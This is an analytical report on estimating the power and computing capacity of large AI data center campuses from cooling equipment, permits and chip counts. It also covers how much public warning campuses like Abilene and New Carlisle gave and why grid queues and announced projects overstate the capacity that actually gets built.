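Once researchers have identified the cooling equipment, they count the units and measure the fans. Epoch AI has fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relate a unit's capacity to its type, size, number of fans and fan diameter. The first step is:

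IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is needed because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Cooling capacity should therefore be somewhere between IT power and facility power. Multiplying IT power by the usual ratio of 1.2 or 1.4 gives facility power, and two more steps lead from IT power to computing capacity:

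chip count = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = chip count × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Server overhead covers the other parts of each server, and IT overhead covers equipment such as the switches between servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. It often has to infer the chip type from the owner and the date, assuming companies install chips about three months after buying them.

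If a company discloses the number and type of chips, the calculation can run the other way:

IT power = chip count × server power per chip × IT overhead

Epoch AI trusts this version more than the cooling model, but companies seldom disclose enough to use it.

### Google Omaha, from cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI's published example describes one Omaha building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. As a check, Epoch AI uses the water flow in the state permit, 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, three gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

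144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The permit figure is almost identical to Epoch AI's 210.5 MW, but it covers two buildings. The NDEE fact sheet lists fourteen towers, seven at each building, with two cells per tower and 5,160 gallons per minute per cell. One building therefore has half the total flow, or about 106 MW of cooling. Either Epoch AI's figure also covers both buildings, or its model gave twice the correct value for one.

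The first explanation seems more likely, because Epoch AI's own page for the campus gives 79 MW of IT power per building, which fits 106 MW of cooling much better than 210.5 MW. Cooling capacity would still be 1.34 times IT power, which is high, since Google's facilities usually draw 1.2 times their IT power, or 95 MW here. One spare tower per building would explain the difference, because the other six could remove 91 MW of heat, a more ordinary 1.15 times IT power.

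The generators provide another check on the estimate of facility power. At full load, the 81 main generators at the first two buildings burn fuel at a rate of about 590 MW. Diesel generators typically turn 35 to 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, so these would supply about 205 to 235 MW. At 95 MW of facility power each, the two buildings would need 190 MW, which leaves a sensible margin for breakdowns. Cleanview lists the first building at 87 MW, which is between Epoch AI's figure for IT power and the facility power calculated from that figure.

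For the third building, the number of chips can be estimated by assuming that Google filled it with its TPU v7 chip. Figures for another campus in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* imply that each of these chips uses about 960 watts and performs about 4.6 × 10^15 operations per second:

chip count = 79,000,000 ÷ (960 × 1.74) ≈ 47,000

H100-equivalents = 47,000 × 4.6 × 10^15 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 110,000

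Epoch AI's estimate for the building is 111,000. Its estimates for the other buildings are very different, even though it assigns each of them 79 MW.

| Omaha building | First year running | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | 2026 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 (projected) | 2028 | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 (projected) | 2028 | 401,000 | 5,080 |

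By these projections, the fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first with the same power. The rule of thumb of 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt therefore works only for campuses running in about 2026. Applying it to Omaha's fifth building would underestimate the building's capacity by a factor of five.

### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

The evidence for Abilene is far better than for most campuses. Epoch AI collected six estimates of its facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent.

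Simple arithmetic gives similar answers. The first building holds about 50,000 Nvidia chips that use roughly 1,200 watts each, or 60 MW in total. Multiplying by 2.44, the ratio of campus power to chip power for a standard Nvidia design, gives 146 MW. The two substations have a combined capacity of about 1,200 MW, or 150 MW for each of the eight buildings.

In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 75 percent of the total. That is 103 MW per building, matching the IT power that the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier. With a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.4, each building's facility power would be 144 MW, very close to the estimate Epoch AI chose. If Epoch AI had used the highest of its six estimates, it would have expected about 1,090 MW of IT power at the finished campus, compared with the 824 MW implied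 by Oracle's figures.

Epoch AI's database showed only four buildings in operation until late October, about seven weeks after Oracle had reported six.

### How wrong the estimates can be

By Epoch AI's own reckoning, about one in five of its IT power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

The cooling model could in principle be off by a factor of two, because the same unit can remove between half and twice the predicted heat, depending on how the operator runs it. When Epoch AI compared the model's results with other evidence, such as chip counts, the results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. Errors at new sites may be larger, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same evidence.

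The model also depends on correctly identifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, so the model estimated 1.5 GW for one building. The researchers realized this was impossible for a building of that size, but a smaller error would be harder to catch.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. The cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, so analysts need permits, company statements or other evidence of the power supply. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

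A good estimate of a campus's power doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its computing capacity. In October 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about the chips planned for a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Its projection of the campus's capacity fell from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, although the update listed no change in power.

Missing permits cause the most trouble before construction starts. Some local governments don't put permits online, and satellite images can't show how many more buildings a company intends to add. Even a published permit doesn't commit the company to a schedule. Microsoft paused work on Fairwater's second phase in January 2025, and outsiders could learn when it had resumed only from later images or a company statement.

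## How much warning have real campuses given?

Five large American campuses are far enough along to measure the warning time: New Carlisle, Stargate Abilene, Meta's Prometheus (New Albany, Ohio), Microsoft's Fairwater (Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin) and Meta's Hyperion (Holly Ridge, Louisiana). Only New Carlisle and Abilene have reached 1 GW of facility power. A careful reader of public information could have known about their first buildings 14 to 18 months before those buildings started running, and about the campuses 27 months before they reached 1 GW.

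| Campus | First recognizable evidence | Land clearing begins | First AI buildings running | 1 GW of facility power | Warning of first buildings (months) | Warning of 1 GW (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | December 2023 | February 9, 2024 | June 23, 2025 | March 23, 2026 | 18 | 27 |
| Abilene | July 18, 2024 | May 31, 2024 | September 26, 2025 | November 1, 2026 | 14 | 27 |
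| Prometheus | July 2025 | April 14, 2022 | October 14, 2025 | July 2027 (projected) | 3 | 24 |
| Fairwater | July 2023 | July 14, 2023 | April 16, 2026 | May 2028 (projected) | 33 | 58 |
| Hyperion | December 4, 2024 | December 20, 2024 | End of 2028 (projected) | End of 2028 (projected) | 49 | 49 |

"First recognizable evidence" means the first public information that pointed to a large data center on the site. For Prometheus, it means the first that pointed to a large AI data center. The clearing and starting dates come from Epoch AI, and many are estimates.

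Epoch AI's timelines list IT power. One gigawatt of facility power corresponds to 833 MW of IT power at the usual facility-to-IT ratio of 1.2, or 714 MW at Abilene's ratio of 1.4. New Carlisle's IT power rose from 626 to 910 MW in March 2026, when Epoch AI began counting Buildings 12 to 16 as running, and its facility power rose from about 750 to 1,090 MW. Abilene's last two buildings raised its facility power from about 865 to 1,150 MW.

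### New Carlisle and Abilene

County officials in Indiana had reportedly been meeting with a company called Razor5 since May 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *800 acre data center campus planned in northern Indiana*. In November the county's redevelopment commission approved an agreement with the company, whose name revealed nothing about its business. In December a local newspaper suggested that the project was a data center, and someone mentioned Amazon at a county council meeting.

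By early 2024 excavators were preparing a three-to-four-acre pad for an electrical substation near New Carlisle. The county's economic development director explained in Hometown News Now's *Mystery Project Near New Carlisle Already Underway* that Razor5 had to show the utility, AEP, that its sites would be ready when AEP could deliver power. The need for a grid connection therefore produced some of the earliest visible construction. That construction didn't prove a campus would follow, because the director also said the company would be willing to level the site and sell it if it couldn't get power.

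The project's scale became public in April 2024, when WVPE's *Razor5 project could total $11 billion in investment, documents say* (2024) reported the figure from tax documents. Amazon's involvement was still a rumor. About two weeks later, the Indiana Economic Development Corporation (2024) announced that Amazon's cloud business was the developer.

PJM's planning slides gave the size of the grid connection in October 2024, only eight months before the first buildings started and 17 months before the campus reached 1 GW. Someone who read only grid planning papers would have learned about New Carlisle ten months later than someone who read the local news.

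Public evidence of a large campus at Abilene appeared much earlier, but CoinDesk (2021) reported that its data centers would host bitcoin mining and "high throughput computing." The energy technology company Lancium announced the campus in December 2021, saying it would start at 200 MW and could grow past 1 GW. Lancium and its customers planned to invest $2.4 billion over 20 years, according to the Texas Economic Development Corporation (2021), whereas Epoch AI puts the cost of the AI campus now on the site at $31 billion.

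Nothing in the 2021 Abilene announcement pointed to frontier AI, although counting from it would give 45 months of warning for the first building. The announcement did show where a gigawatt of power might become available, a good reason to keep watching the site. Crusoe (2024) announced the AI data center on July 18, 2024, seven weeks after crews began clearing land. That announcement gave the location, a first phase of 200 MW and plans to expand on a 1.2 GW site.

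### Prometheus, Fairwater and Hyperion

Prometheus gave the least warning because Meta converted an ordinary data center campus. The campus began in 2017 as a conventional site and switched to AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* dates the clearing for Building 1 to April 2022, but anyone who noticed it would probably have expected another conventional data center. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Prometheus in July 2025, and Building 1 was running AI chips about three months later.

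Meta also put up rows of large weatherproof tents to hold more chips. According to Baxtel's *Meta*, city permits show that work on one row of six began between April and August 2025. By the end of August 2026, infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roof vents of four tents, apparently in the same row. Even a tent therefore took at least a year. Epoch AI had found that the gas plant beside the row was still under construction in May.

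Fairwater gave more warning than Microsoft's account suggests, because evidence of a very large campus appeared before the company's announcement. Microsoft (2026) dates that announcement to May 2024, 23 months before the first building started. But Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the land clearing to July 2023. When excavation began, Bisnow's *Microsoft Breaks Ground On $1B Data Center Campus At Former Foxconn Site* named Microsoft and reported that the site could receive more than 700 MW.

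At Hyperion, Meta approached the utility, Entergy, in January 2024. Parish leaders approved financing terms that July without fully disclosing Meta's involvement, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*. Louisiana Economic Development announced the project publicly in December, in *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Optimized*. Outsiders missed the first eleven months of planning, but they will probably have about four years of warning because the buildings have to wait for power. Three were complete in September 2026, but in *Meta Hyperion*, Epoch AI doesn't expect them to run until the end of 2028, when Entergy expects to finish the first two gas plants. If Entergy can supply a few buildings from the existing grid before then, the warning for those buildings will be shorter.

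### Epoch AI's build-time study

Epoch AI has studied how long campuses like these take to build. Its researchers date three milestones for each one:

- **Start of construction** is when images or local permits first show land clearing or building work.
- **First operation** is when official documents or images first indicate that the campus is running. A finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place counts.
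- **1 GW** is when facility power reaches that level, even if the campus isn't finished.

The researchers seldom see a building start up, so by default they assume it starts 150 days after its roof is complete. This allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, they wait for evidence of both.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports times of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW. Epoch AI (2025) summarized this result in a newsletter, writing that gigawatt-scale build times "can be 2 years or less." No campus in the study had yet reached 1 GW, so the end date of every interval was a forecast. The shortest interval, 12 months, was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

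In November 2025, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle and Abilene to reach 1 GW about 23 and 26 months after land clearing began. It now estimates that they took 25 and 29 months, so two years is a little optimistic for these two. Prometheus, Fairwater and Hyperion are all on course to take four years or more.

The 150-day assumption looks too short. Abilene's first building had a complete shell in December 2024, according to Cleanview, and started running about nine months later. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI did not judge Buildings 8 to 11 to be running until more than seven months after their roofs were complete. One group of tents at Prometheus had roofs by January 2026, but Epoch AI expected them to start running at the end of November, once their gas plant was ready.

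New Carlisle's place in the table depends on the same rule of thumb, which was used to estimate when its first seven buildings started running. By June 2025, their roofs had been complete for just over five months. If they started running nine months after their roofs were complete, as Abilene's first building did, they started around October 2025 and the warning was 22 months instead of 18. That October, the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which fits seven buildings.

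### How the start and end points change the answer

The next table counts the months from land clearing and from the official announcement.

| Campus | Clearing to first buildings | Announcement to first buildings | Clearing to 1 GW | Announcement to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 16 | 14 | 25 | 23 |
| Abilene | 16 | 14 | 29 | 27 |
| Prometheus | 42 | 3 | 63 | 24 |
| Fairwater | 33 | 23 | 58 | 48 |
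| Hyperion | 48 | 49 | 48 | 49 |

At four of the five campuses, crews cleared land before the official announcement. At New Carlisle and Abilene, measuring from land clearing instead of the announcement changes the warning time by only two months, while measuring to the full gigawatt instead of the first buildings changes it by 9 to 13 months. The starting point matters much more at Prometheus, where crews cleared land more than three years before anyone outside Meta could have known what the buildings would hold.

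Permits can come at almost any point in the sequence. New Carlisle's main rezoning vote, described in Data Center Dynamics' *Indiana council votes to turn agricultural land into data center campus*, came in March 2024, after clearing had begun but before the announcement. The vote gave 15 months of warning for the first buildings and 24 months for 1 GW.

The end point can also depend on a company's wording. Microsoft said that Fairwater was operational on April 16, 2026, and called it "fully operational" in a June 23 statement. Epoch AI notes that some companies count from when a site first draws power and others from when its computers first come online. The two Fairwater dates are only about two months apart, but that would be most of the warning that Prometheus gave.

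### Why expansions give more warning

A company has the most reason to hide its first buildings, since landowners may raise their prices if they learn who is buying. The first phase may also need little new power equipment. Abilene already had a 200 MW substation, which the owners had expanded in 2024, and Epoch AI judged that it could supply the first two buildings. The much larger substation for the rest of the campus was still unfinished when Building 1 started running, so anyone waiting for its completion would have missed the first phase.

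When a company expands an existing campus, outsiders already know the address and the owner, and have seen how long the earlier buildings took. At New Carlisle, the outline of a site for 14 more buildings was visible in February 2026, and Epoch AI expects them to be running in March 2028. That would be 25 months of warning for 888 MW of IT power, more than twice that of the first seven buildings. In early 2026, Microsoft received approval for 15 more buildings at Fairwater, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026). Epoch AI expects nine new buildings there to be running in May 2028.

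These expansion figures are partly assumptions. The Fairwater date adds a typical two-year build to May 2026, when crews were grading the land, and the New Carlisle date assumes the new buildings will take as long as the first sixteen.

Abilene is a completed example of an expansion. Crusoe announced in March 2025 that it had started work on six more buildings there, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025). The first two began operating about 14 months later, no longer than the warning for Building 1. The next two took about 18 months and the last two about 19, so the extra warning was modest when counted from the expansion's own announcement. Counted from Crusoe's original announcement in July 2024, the warning for the last two buildings was 27 months, mainly because they were the last to begin operating.

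Even a long warning can badly understate a campus's final size. According to Asim's *Meta's $50B Louisiana Bet*, Meta announced Hyperion as a campus of roughly 2 GW and had raised the plan to 5 GW by July 2026. Anyone who learned about the campus in December 2024 therefore had notice of less than half the capacity Meta now plans. Fortune (2026) reported that some projects, including this one, were growing so quickly that local communities might struggle to notice in time to object.

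### How far to trust these numbers

Five campuses are too few to give a reliable average, and three of them haven't reached 1 GW. SynMax analyzed data center construction more broadly and found that the median build in 2025 took five months less than older planning models assumed. Building times varied widely, but SynMax advised planners to stop adding time for larger sites. These findings suggest that a very large campus can be built quickly, but they don't show how early the public could have known about one.

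Gaps between satellite images make these dates imprecise. Free images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, but detailed ones come irregularly. Epoch AI's timeline for Fairwater has no entries between July 2023 and September 2025. At Hyperion, Epoch AI recorded foundations in October 2025 and then nothing until April 2026, when two buildings already had roofs.

When several buildings start between observations, a campus can pass 1 GW well before anyone records it. Epoch AI warns that capacity could already be 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time it is recorded. The projection for Fairwater also groups buildings together, adding all nine new ones on one day in May 2028. The first of them alone would take the campus past 1 GW, so the 58 months of warning in the table is probably too high.

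Researchers' readings of images can also be inconsistent. Epoch AI describes New Carlisle's expansion site as bare on June 3, 2026, with no foundations visible, but its forecast for the site relies on foundations that it says were visible in May.

Hindsight is a bigger problem than any of these. By the time Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, crews had cleared land at all five campuses and the first AI buildings were running at three. Researchers could work backward from a known address to a rezoning vote or a patch of bare earth. Someone looking forward from 2023 would have had to pick New Carlisle out of every county where an unfamiliar company was buying farmland. The warning times in the table are therefore closer to the most warning an attentive outsider could have had than to the warning people actually had.

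Companies also went on to build all five campuses, but a groundbreaking does not guarantee that the planned project will follow. Fairwater stands partly on land meant for a huge Foxconn factory complex, where Donald Trump and other politicians attended a groundbreaking in June 2018.

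## How many announced projects get built, and how late?

Most proposals for large data centers don't get as far as the five campuses in the previous section. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), companies will probably use only about a quarter of the power in the proposals Uptime tracks. Many are speculative, meaning the developer lacks the land, finance, equipment or customer needed to build the campus. Projects that go ahead often open late, and analysts spent much of 2026 arguing about how often.

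### Why queues and announcements overstate what is coming

A wave of withdrawn grid connection requests doesn't by itself mean that frontier scaling is slowing, because a company can file several requests for the same campus. A request costs very little compared with building the campus. A company that wants one 1 GW campus can ask five utilities for 1 GW each, see which can deliver soonest, then drop the other four requests and still build everything it planned. Until it drops them, the queues contain 5 GW of requests for a 1 GW campus.

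Land speculators also request grid connections, because land with a connection, or a good prospect of one, is worth more to a data center company. Some businesses specialize in selling or leasing such land. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, describe landowners and developers announcing projects based on preliminary power estimates, often without financing, grid studies or equipment orders. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts. The firm counted over 500 GW of requests from large customers across the United States in December 2025 and over 1,000 GW six months later.

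Some of these businesses do end up with a frontier campus. SemiAnalysis counts Lancium, the company behind the Abilene site, among the successful sellers of powered land.

Other announced projects show no sign of being built. In March 2025, Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus in Laredo, Texas, with the first 300 MW due in 2026. SemiAnalysis found no news of it since, no construction in satellite images, and little on the company's website except a contact button. Data City is still one of the seven largest proposals on Uptime Institute's list.

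### The Texas queue

ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, had 63 GW of requests from large customers at the end of 2024 and 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). By April 2026 the total was more than 410 GW. Demand on the whole grid had never exceeded 85.5 GW, a record set in August 2023, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*.

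SemiAnalysis judged 311 GW of the April requests to be "phantom" data center demand. Removing that leaves about 100 GW. Data centers made up about 87 percent of the original total, so they would account for a little under half of what remains.

According to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, ERCOT's own report for April gives a slightly higher total, 445.8 GW, and breaks it down by how far each request has progressed.

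| Progress by April 2026 | Size (GW) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Studies approved | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to start, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The 321 GW without studies is close to SemiAnalysis's 311 GW, but the two figures measure different things. A request can lack studies simply because it is new. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) mentions 137 requests, for about 140 GW, that arrived shortly before March and were not yet in the totals. Some of those requests may be serious.

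Even customers with permission to start don't use all the power they asked for. The same update lists 9,042 MW of approved projects. Their individual peaks in one month added up to 3,883 MW, or 43 percent of the approved amount. Some sites were presumably still installing equipment, and bitcoin miners often switch off when electricity is expensive.

### What share of projects companies complete

Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and sells research on them, has followed more than 350 proposals of over 100 MW since 2021. It expects companies to build half of them, and half of those to reach their planned power:

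share of planned power used = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

This calculation seems too pessimistic, because it gives no credit for a campus that opens but stays smaller than planned. If such campuses reach half their planned power on average, the share becomes:

share of planned power used = 0.25 + (0.25 × 0.5) = 0.375

The true share could still be near a quarter if the largest proposals fail most often, which is plausible because they include projects like Data City.

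Uptime's estimate is mostly a forecast, because only 12 percent of the projects proposed from 2021 to 2024 had an early phase running by January 2026. Another 37 percent were in early phases but not yet running, 48 percent were uncertain, delayed or stalled, and 3 percent had been canceled. Companies proposed 36 GW from 2021 through 2023, 89 GW in 2024 and 181 GW in 2025, so a completion rate based on the older projects may not hold for the newer ones.

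Power plants have a longer record than data centers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that 13 percent of the generating capacity for which developers requested grid connections between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, and that developers had withdrawn their requests for three quarters of it, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). The completion rate for data centers may differ, but their developers have some of the same reasons to file more requests than they need.

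### Ten announced campuses

If ten companies each announce a 1 GW campus, Uptime's figure gives an expected capacity of 2.5 GW, and the less pessimistic version gives 3.75 GW. Some of the ten will be much more credible than others, so an analyst who has checked deeds, permits and satellite images can make a better estimate than by applying a single average to all of them.

One way to do this is with odds, meaning the number of campuses that companies complete for each number they abandon. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds:

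new odds = old odds × (how common the evidence is among completed campuses ÷ how common it is among abandoned ones)

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that when there is nothing but an announcement, companies complete one campus for every four they abandon, a 20 percent chance. Proof that the developer controls the site is four times as common among completed campuses, so it raises the odds to 1 to 1. Among campuses with site control, orders for transformers and other slow equipment are again four times as common in the completed group. Visible construction then multiplies the odds by five. If completed campuses use 75 percent of their planned power on average:

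expected capacity = 10 GW × chance of completion × 0.75

| Evidence for all ten campuses | Odds of completion | Chance of completion | Expected capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | 1 to 4 | 20% | 1.5 |
| Site control | 1 to 1 | 50% | 3.8 |
| Site control and ordered equipment | 4 to 1 | 80% | 6.0 |
| All of these and visible construction | 20 to 1 | 95% | 7.1 |

A real list would include projects at different stages. If four campuses have only been announced, three have site control, two others have site control and have ordered equipment, and one is under construction, the expected total is about 4.9 completed campuses with 3.6 GW of capacity. If 40 percent of that capacity is more than three months late, about 2.2 GW will be running within three months of the promised dates.

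Analysts using this method can easily count the same evidence twice. A developer that has ordered transformers almost always has a site, so learning about the site afterward should hardly change the odds. The evidence can also be weaker than it sounds. ERCOT accepts an option to buy land as proof of site control, and the Nebraska landowners' agreements with Tenaska were only options. A turbine reservation may not be tied to a particular site.

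Knuhtsen and colleagues use a simpler rule. They consider a project past the riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a definite source of power, and approved permits. They also want to see orders for equipment with long delivery times, because those orders require deposits.

Neither method accounts for a problem that affects many campuses at once. On August 3, 2026, the governor of Texas ordered an audit of data center projects, and ERCOT stopped letting large ones start up. ERCOT (2026) listed 17 projects, with a combined peak demand of 6,608 MW over five years, that needed only the approval to start up. All of them would have scored very well on land, equipment and construction.

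### The 2026 dispute over delays

In February 2026 Sightline Climate, a data firm, warned that up to half of the data center projects due worldwide that year could be late. About 5 GW was under construction and up to 11 GW showed no sign of it, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so the 11 GW could open in 2026 only if developers worked much faster than usual. Bloomberg used Sightline's data in April, and other outlets soon claimed that half of the year's American data centers were delayed or canceled, though Sightline had been tracking only nine canceled projects in February.

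SynMax, the firm that flew heat cameras over data centers in Virginia, compared satellite images with permits, company statements and interviews. It found that about 40 percent of projects due in 2026 were at risk of slipping by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. One example was a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. By early April, crews had cleared six plots and started work on one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle both said the work was on schedule.

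Later that month, Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) announced a paper written with the financial services firm Marex. One of the paper's authors called much of the announced capacity "bragawatts."

In July the firm Currence estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due in 2026 would be late. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Currence found 5 GW under construction and 11 GW with no visible progress. These figures match Sightline's from five months earlier, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

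SemiAnalysis had already replied to the delay claims in June. Over the previous six months, its forecast of how much North American capacity the biggest cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent. Its forecast for colocation (data centers that rent space to other companies) had changed by less than 5 percent.

| Source | What it counted | What it measured | Result |
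|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | Projects due worldwide in 2026 | Risk of delay | Up to 50% |
| SynMax | Projects due in 2026 | Risk of slipping more than three months | About 40% |
| Oxford and Marex | Planned AI data centers | Share behind schedule | 35 to 50% |
| SemiAnalysis | North American capacity in its own forecast | Change in that forecast over six months | About 1% and under 5% |

### Why the numbers differ so much

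Much of the disagreement comes from whose dates each firm uses. Suppose a developer promises a data center for December 2026, but SemiAnalysis has always expected it in June 2027. If it opens in June 2027, it is six months late by the developer's date, but SemiAnalysis never has to change its forecast. So all the percentages in the table could be right.

The developer of a 300 MW campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, about 25 MW was running in mid-December, and the first 50 MW was not complete until January or February 2026. SemiAnalysis still considered ten or eleven months for the first 50 MW very fast by industry standards.

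The firms also disagree about which projects to count. SemiAnalysis argues that Sightline mainly follows large, publicized projects, many from inexperienced developers, and misses much of the ordinary construction by established companies. SemiAnalysis's satellite images show the two biggest cloud companies alone building more than 5 GW for themselves. SemiAnalysis treats Sightline's 5 GW as a US figure, but Axios describes the study as worldwide, and if Axios is right, Sightline missed even more construction.

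A tracker can also assign too much of a campus's capacity to one year. CloudBurst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, with only 50 MW due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that listed all 1.2 GW for that year. When the first phase slips, a tracker using such an estimate counts 1.2 GW as delayed, 24 times the 50 MW the developer had promised for 2026.

SemiAnalysis has the better argument about total capacity. A forecaster estimating how much will open in 2026 should leave out projects that had no land or equipment in 2025. But a stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate, and a small change in the total can hide large delays at some sites if others speed up. As evidence of accuracy, the firm says it correctly predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026. It said this in June, before the outcome was known, so the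 prediction could be checked only against CoreWeave's own guidance.

Several of the firms also profit from the subject. SemiAnalysis, SynMax, Sightline and Currence sell data or forecasts, and an alarming headline or a fierce rebuttal helps advertise them. Marex, which funds the Oxford research program, serves traders in commodities such as copper, whose price depends partly on how much construction the market expects.

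A delay gives outsiders watching a single campus more warning, because the campus starts operating later but the evidence of it appears at the same time. But forecasts of total capacity for the coming year will be too high if they rely on announced dates.

### What the results so far show

According to Sightline, more than a quarter of the 110 data center projects due in 2025 were late, and nearly 6 GW opened. Patrizio reports Currence's finding that developers quietly postponed another 10 percent of projects. Counting those postponements, a little over a third missed their original dates. If half of the 2026 projects are late, that would be clearly worse than 2025.

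The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's last two buildings were running by November, while SemiAnalysis estimates that Oracle's campus in New Mexico had fallen more than a year behind schedule.

The Texas pause will also make the final count hard to interpret. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports BloombergNEF's warning that the audit could hold up that much load. No large data center waiting for ERCOT's approval could start before mid-December. A finished campus that can't open in 2026 because of the audit will be counted the same way as an unfinished one delayed by a shortage of electricians. A fair test would take each firm's list from January 2026, with its dates, and record whether each project opened on time and, if not, why.

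### Study fees and deposits in Texas

Texas has tried to discourage speculative requests with Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law that requires large customers to prove site control and pay a study fee of at least $100,000. The fee might deter speculators with little capital, but it is negligible for a serious developer planning a campus costing tens of billions of dollars.

SemiAnalysis says speculative filings began to slow after the law introduced these requirements. The queue totals are consistent with that only from spring 2026. The queue grew by about 220 GW between November 2025 and April 2026, then stood at 438 GW in June and about 474 GW in early August. The law may have caused the slowdown, but developers may also have rushed to file before ERCOT changed its process.

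In its new Batch Zero process, ERCOT studies customers of 75 MW or more together instead of one at a time. Most of them had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, 2026, according to Butler Snow's *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 1 GW campus, that is $50 million, which is 500 times the minimum study fee but well under 1 percent of the construction cost.

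In preliminary results from *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), about 205 GW of the roughly 498 GW requested was eligible for the study. Requests for another 274 GW lacked a qualifying earlier study, and requests for 20 GW lacked a required computer model of how the site would behave on the grid. These missing studies and models excluded far more capacity than anyone can attribute to the deposit. The excluded projects have not necessarily been cancelled, since ERCOT plans to begin another batch around June 2027.

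The 205 GW is still more than twice the Texas grid's latest demand record, 91.1 GW in July 2026. Signed contracts are better evidence, but they may also overstate what will get built. AEP Texas alone has contracts for 41 GW by 2030 on Senate Bill 6 terms, about 36 GW of it for data centers, according to Data Center Frontier. SemiAnalysis estimates that only about 46 GW of data center demand in the entire state is credible. Either that estimate is too low or some customers won't build everything they have signed for.

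The governor's audit checks whether developers have what they say they have. ERCOT can ask for purchase orders, delivery schedules and construction contracts, and it planned to inspect some sites. Developers responded for 433 of 465 projects, with 97 percent of the capacity, but ERCOT had to send further questions to 80 percent of the developers it reviewed. According to Nexithon Technologies, the usual problems are missing proof of site control, unclear relationships between companies, unproven equipment orders and doubts about how much security developers had posted.

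ERCOT's report, due on December 10, 2026, should give a much better estimate of how much of the queue is real, but outsiders may not learn which projects failed. For the separate review of effects on local communities, ERCOT plans to name the projects that didn't respond, but only in a confidential version.

### Minimum payments in Ohio

Ohio required a stronger financial commitment. In July 2025 state regulators approved special terms for new data centers served by AEP Ohio, another AEP utility. A data center larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it contracts for, even if it uses less, for up to twelve years. It must also show that it can afford this and pay a fee if it leaves early. A company that contracts for 1 GW but uses only 500 MW would pay as if it used 850 MW.

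A developer can afford to lose a study fee on each of five duplicate requests, but it can't sensibly sign five contracts like this for one campus. The terms also discourage developers from asking for more power than they need. AEP Ohio reported that data center requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after the terms took effect. Some of the missing 17 GW was probably speculative or duplicated. The rest may have moved to other utilities or to on-site power, so the drop doesn't show how much capacity developers gave up building.

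## How far does on-site gas power shorten the warning?

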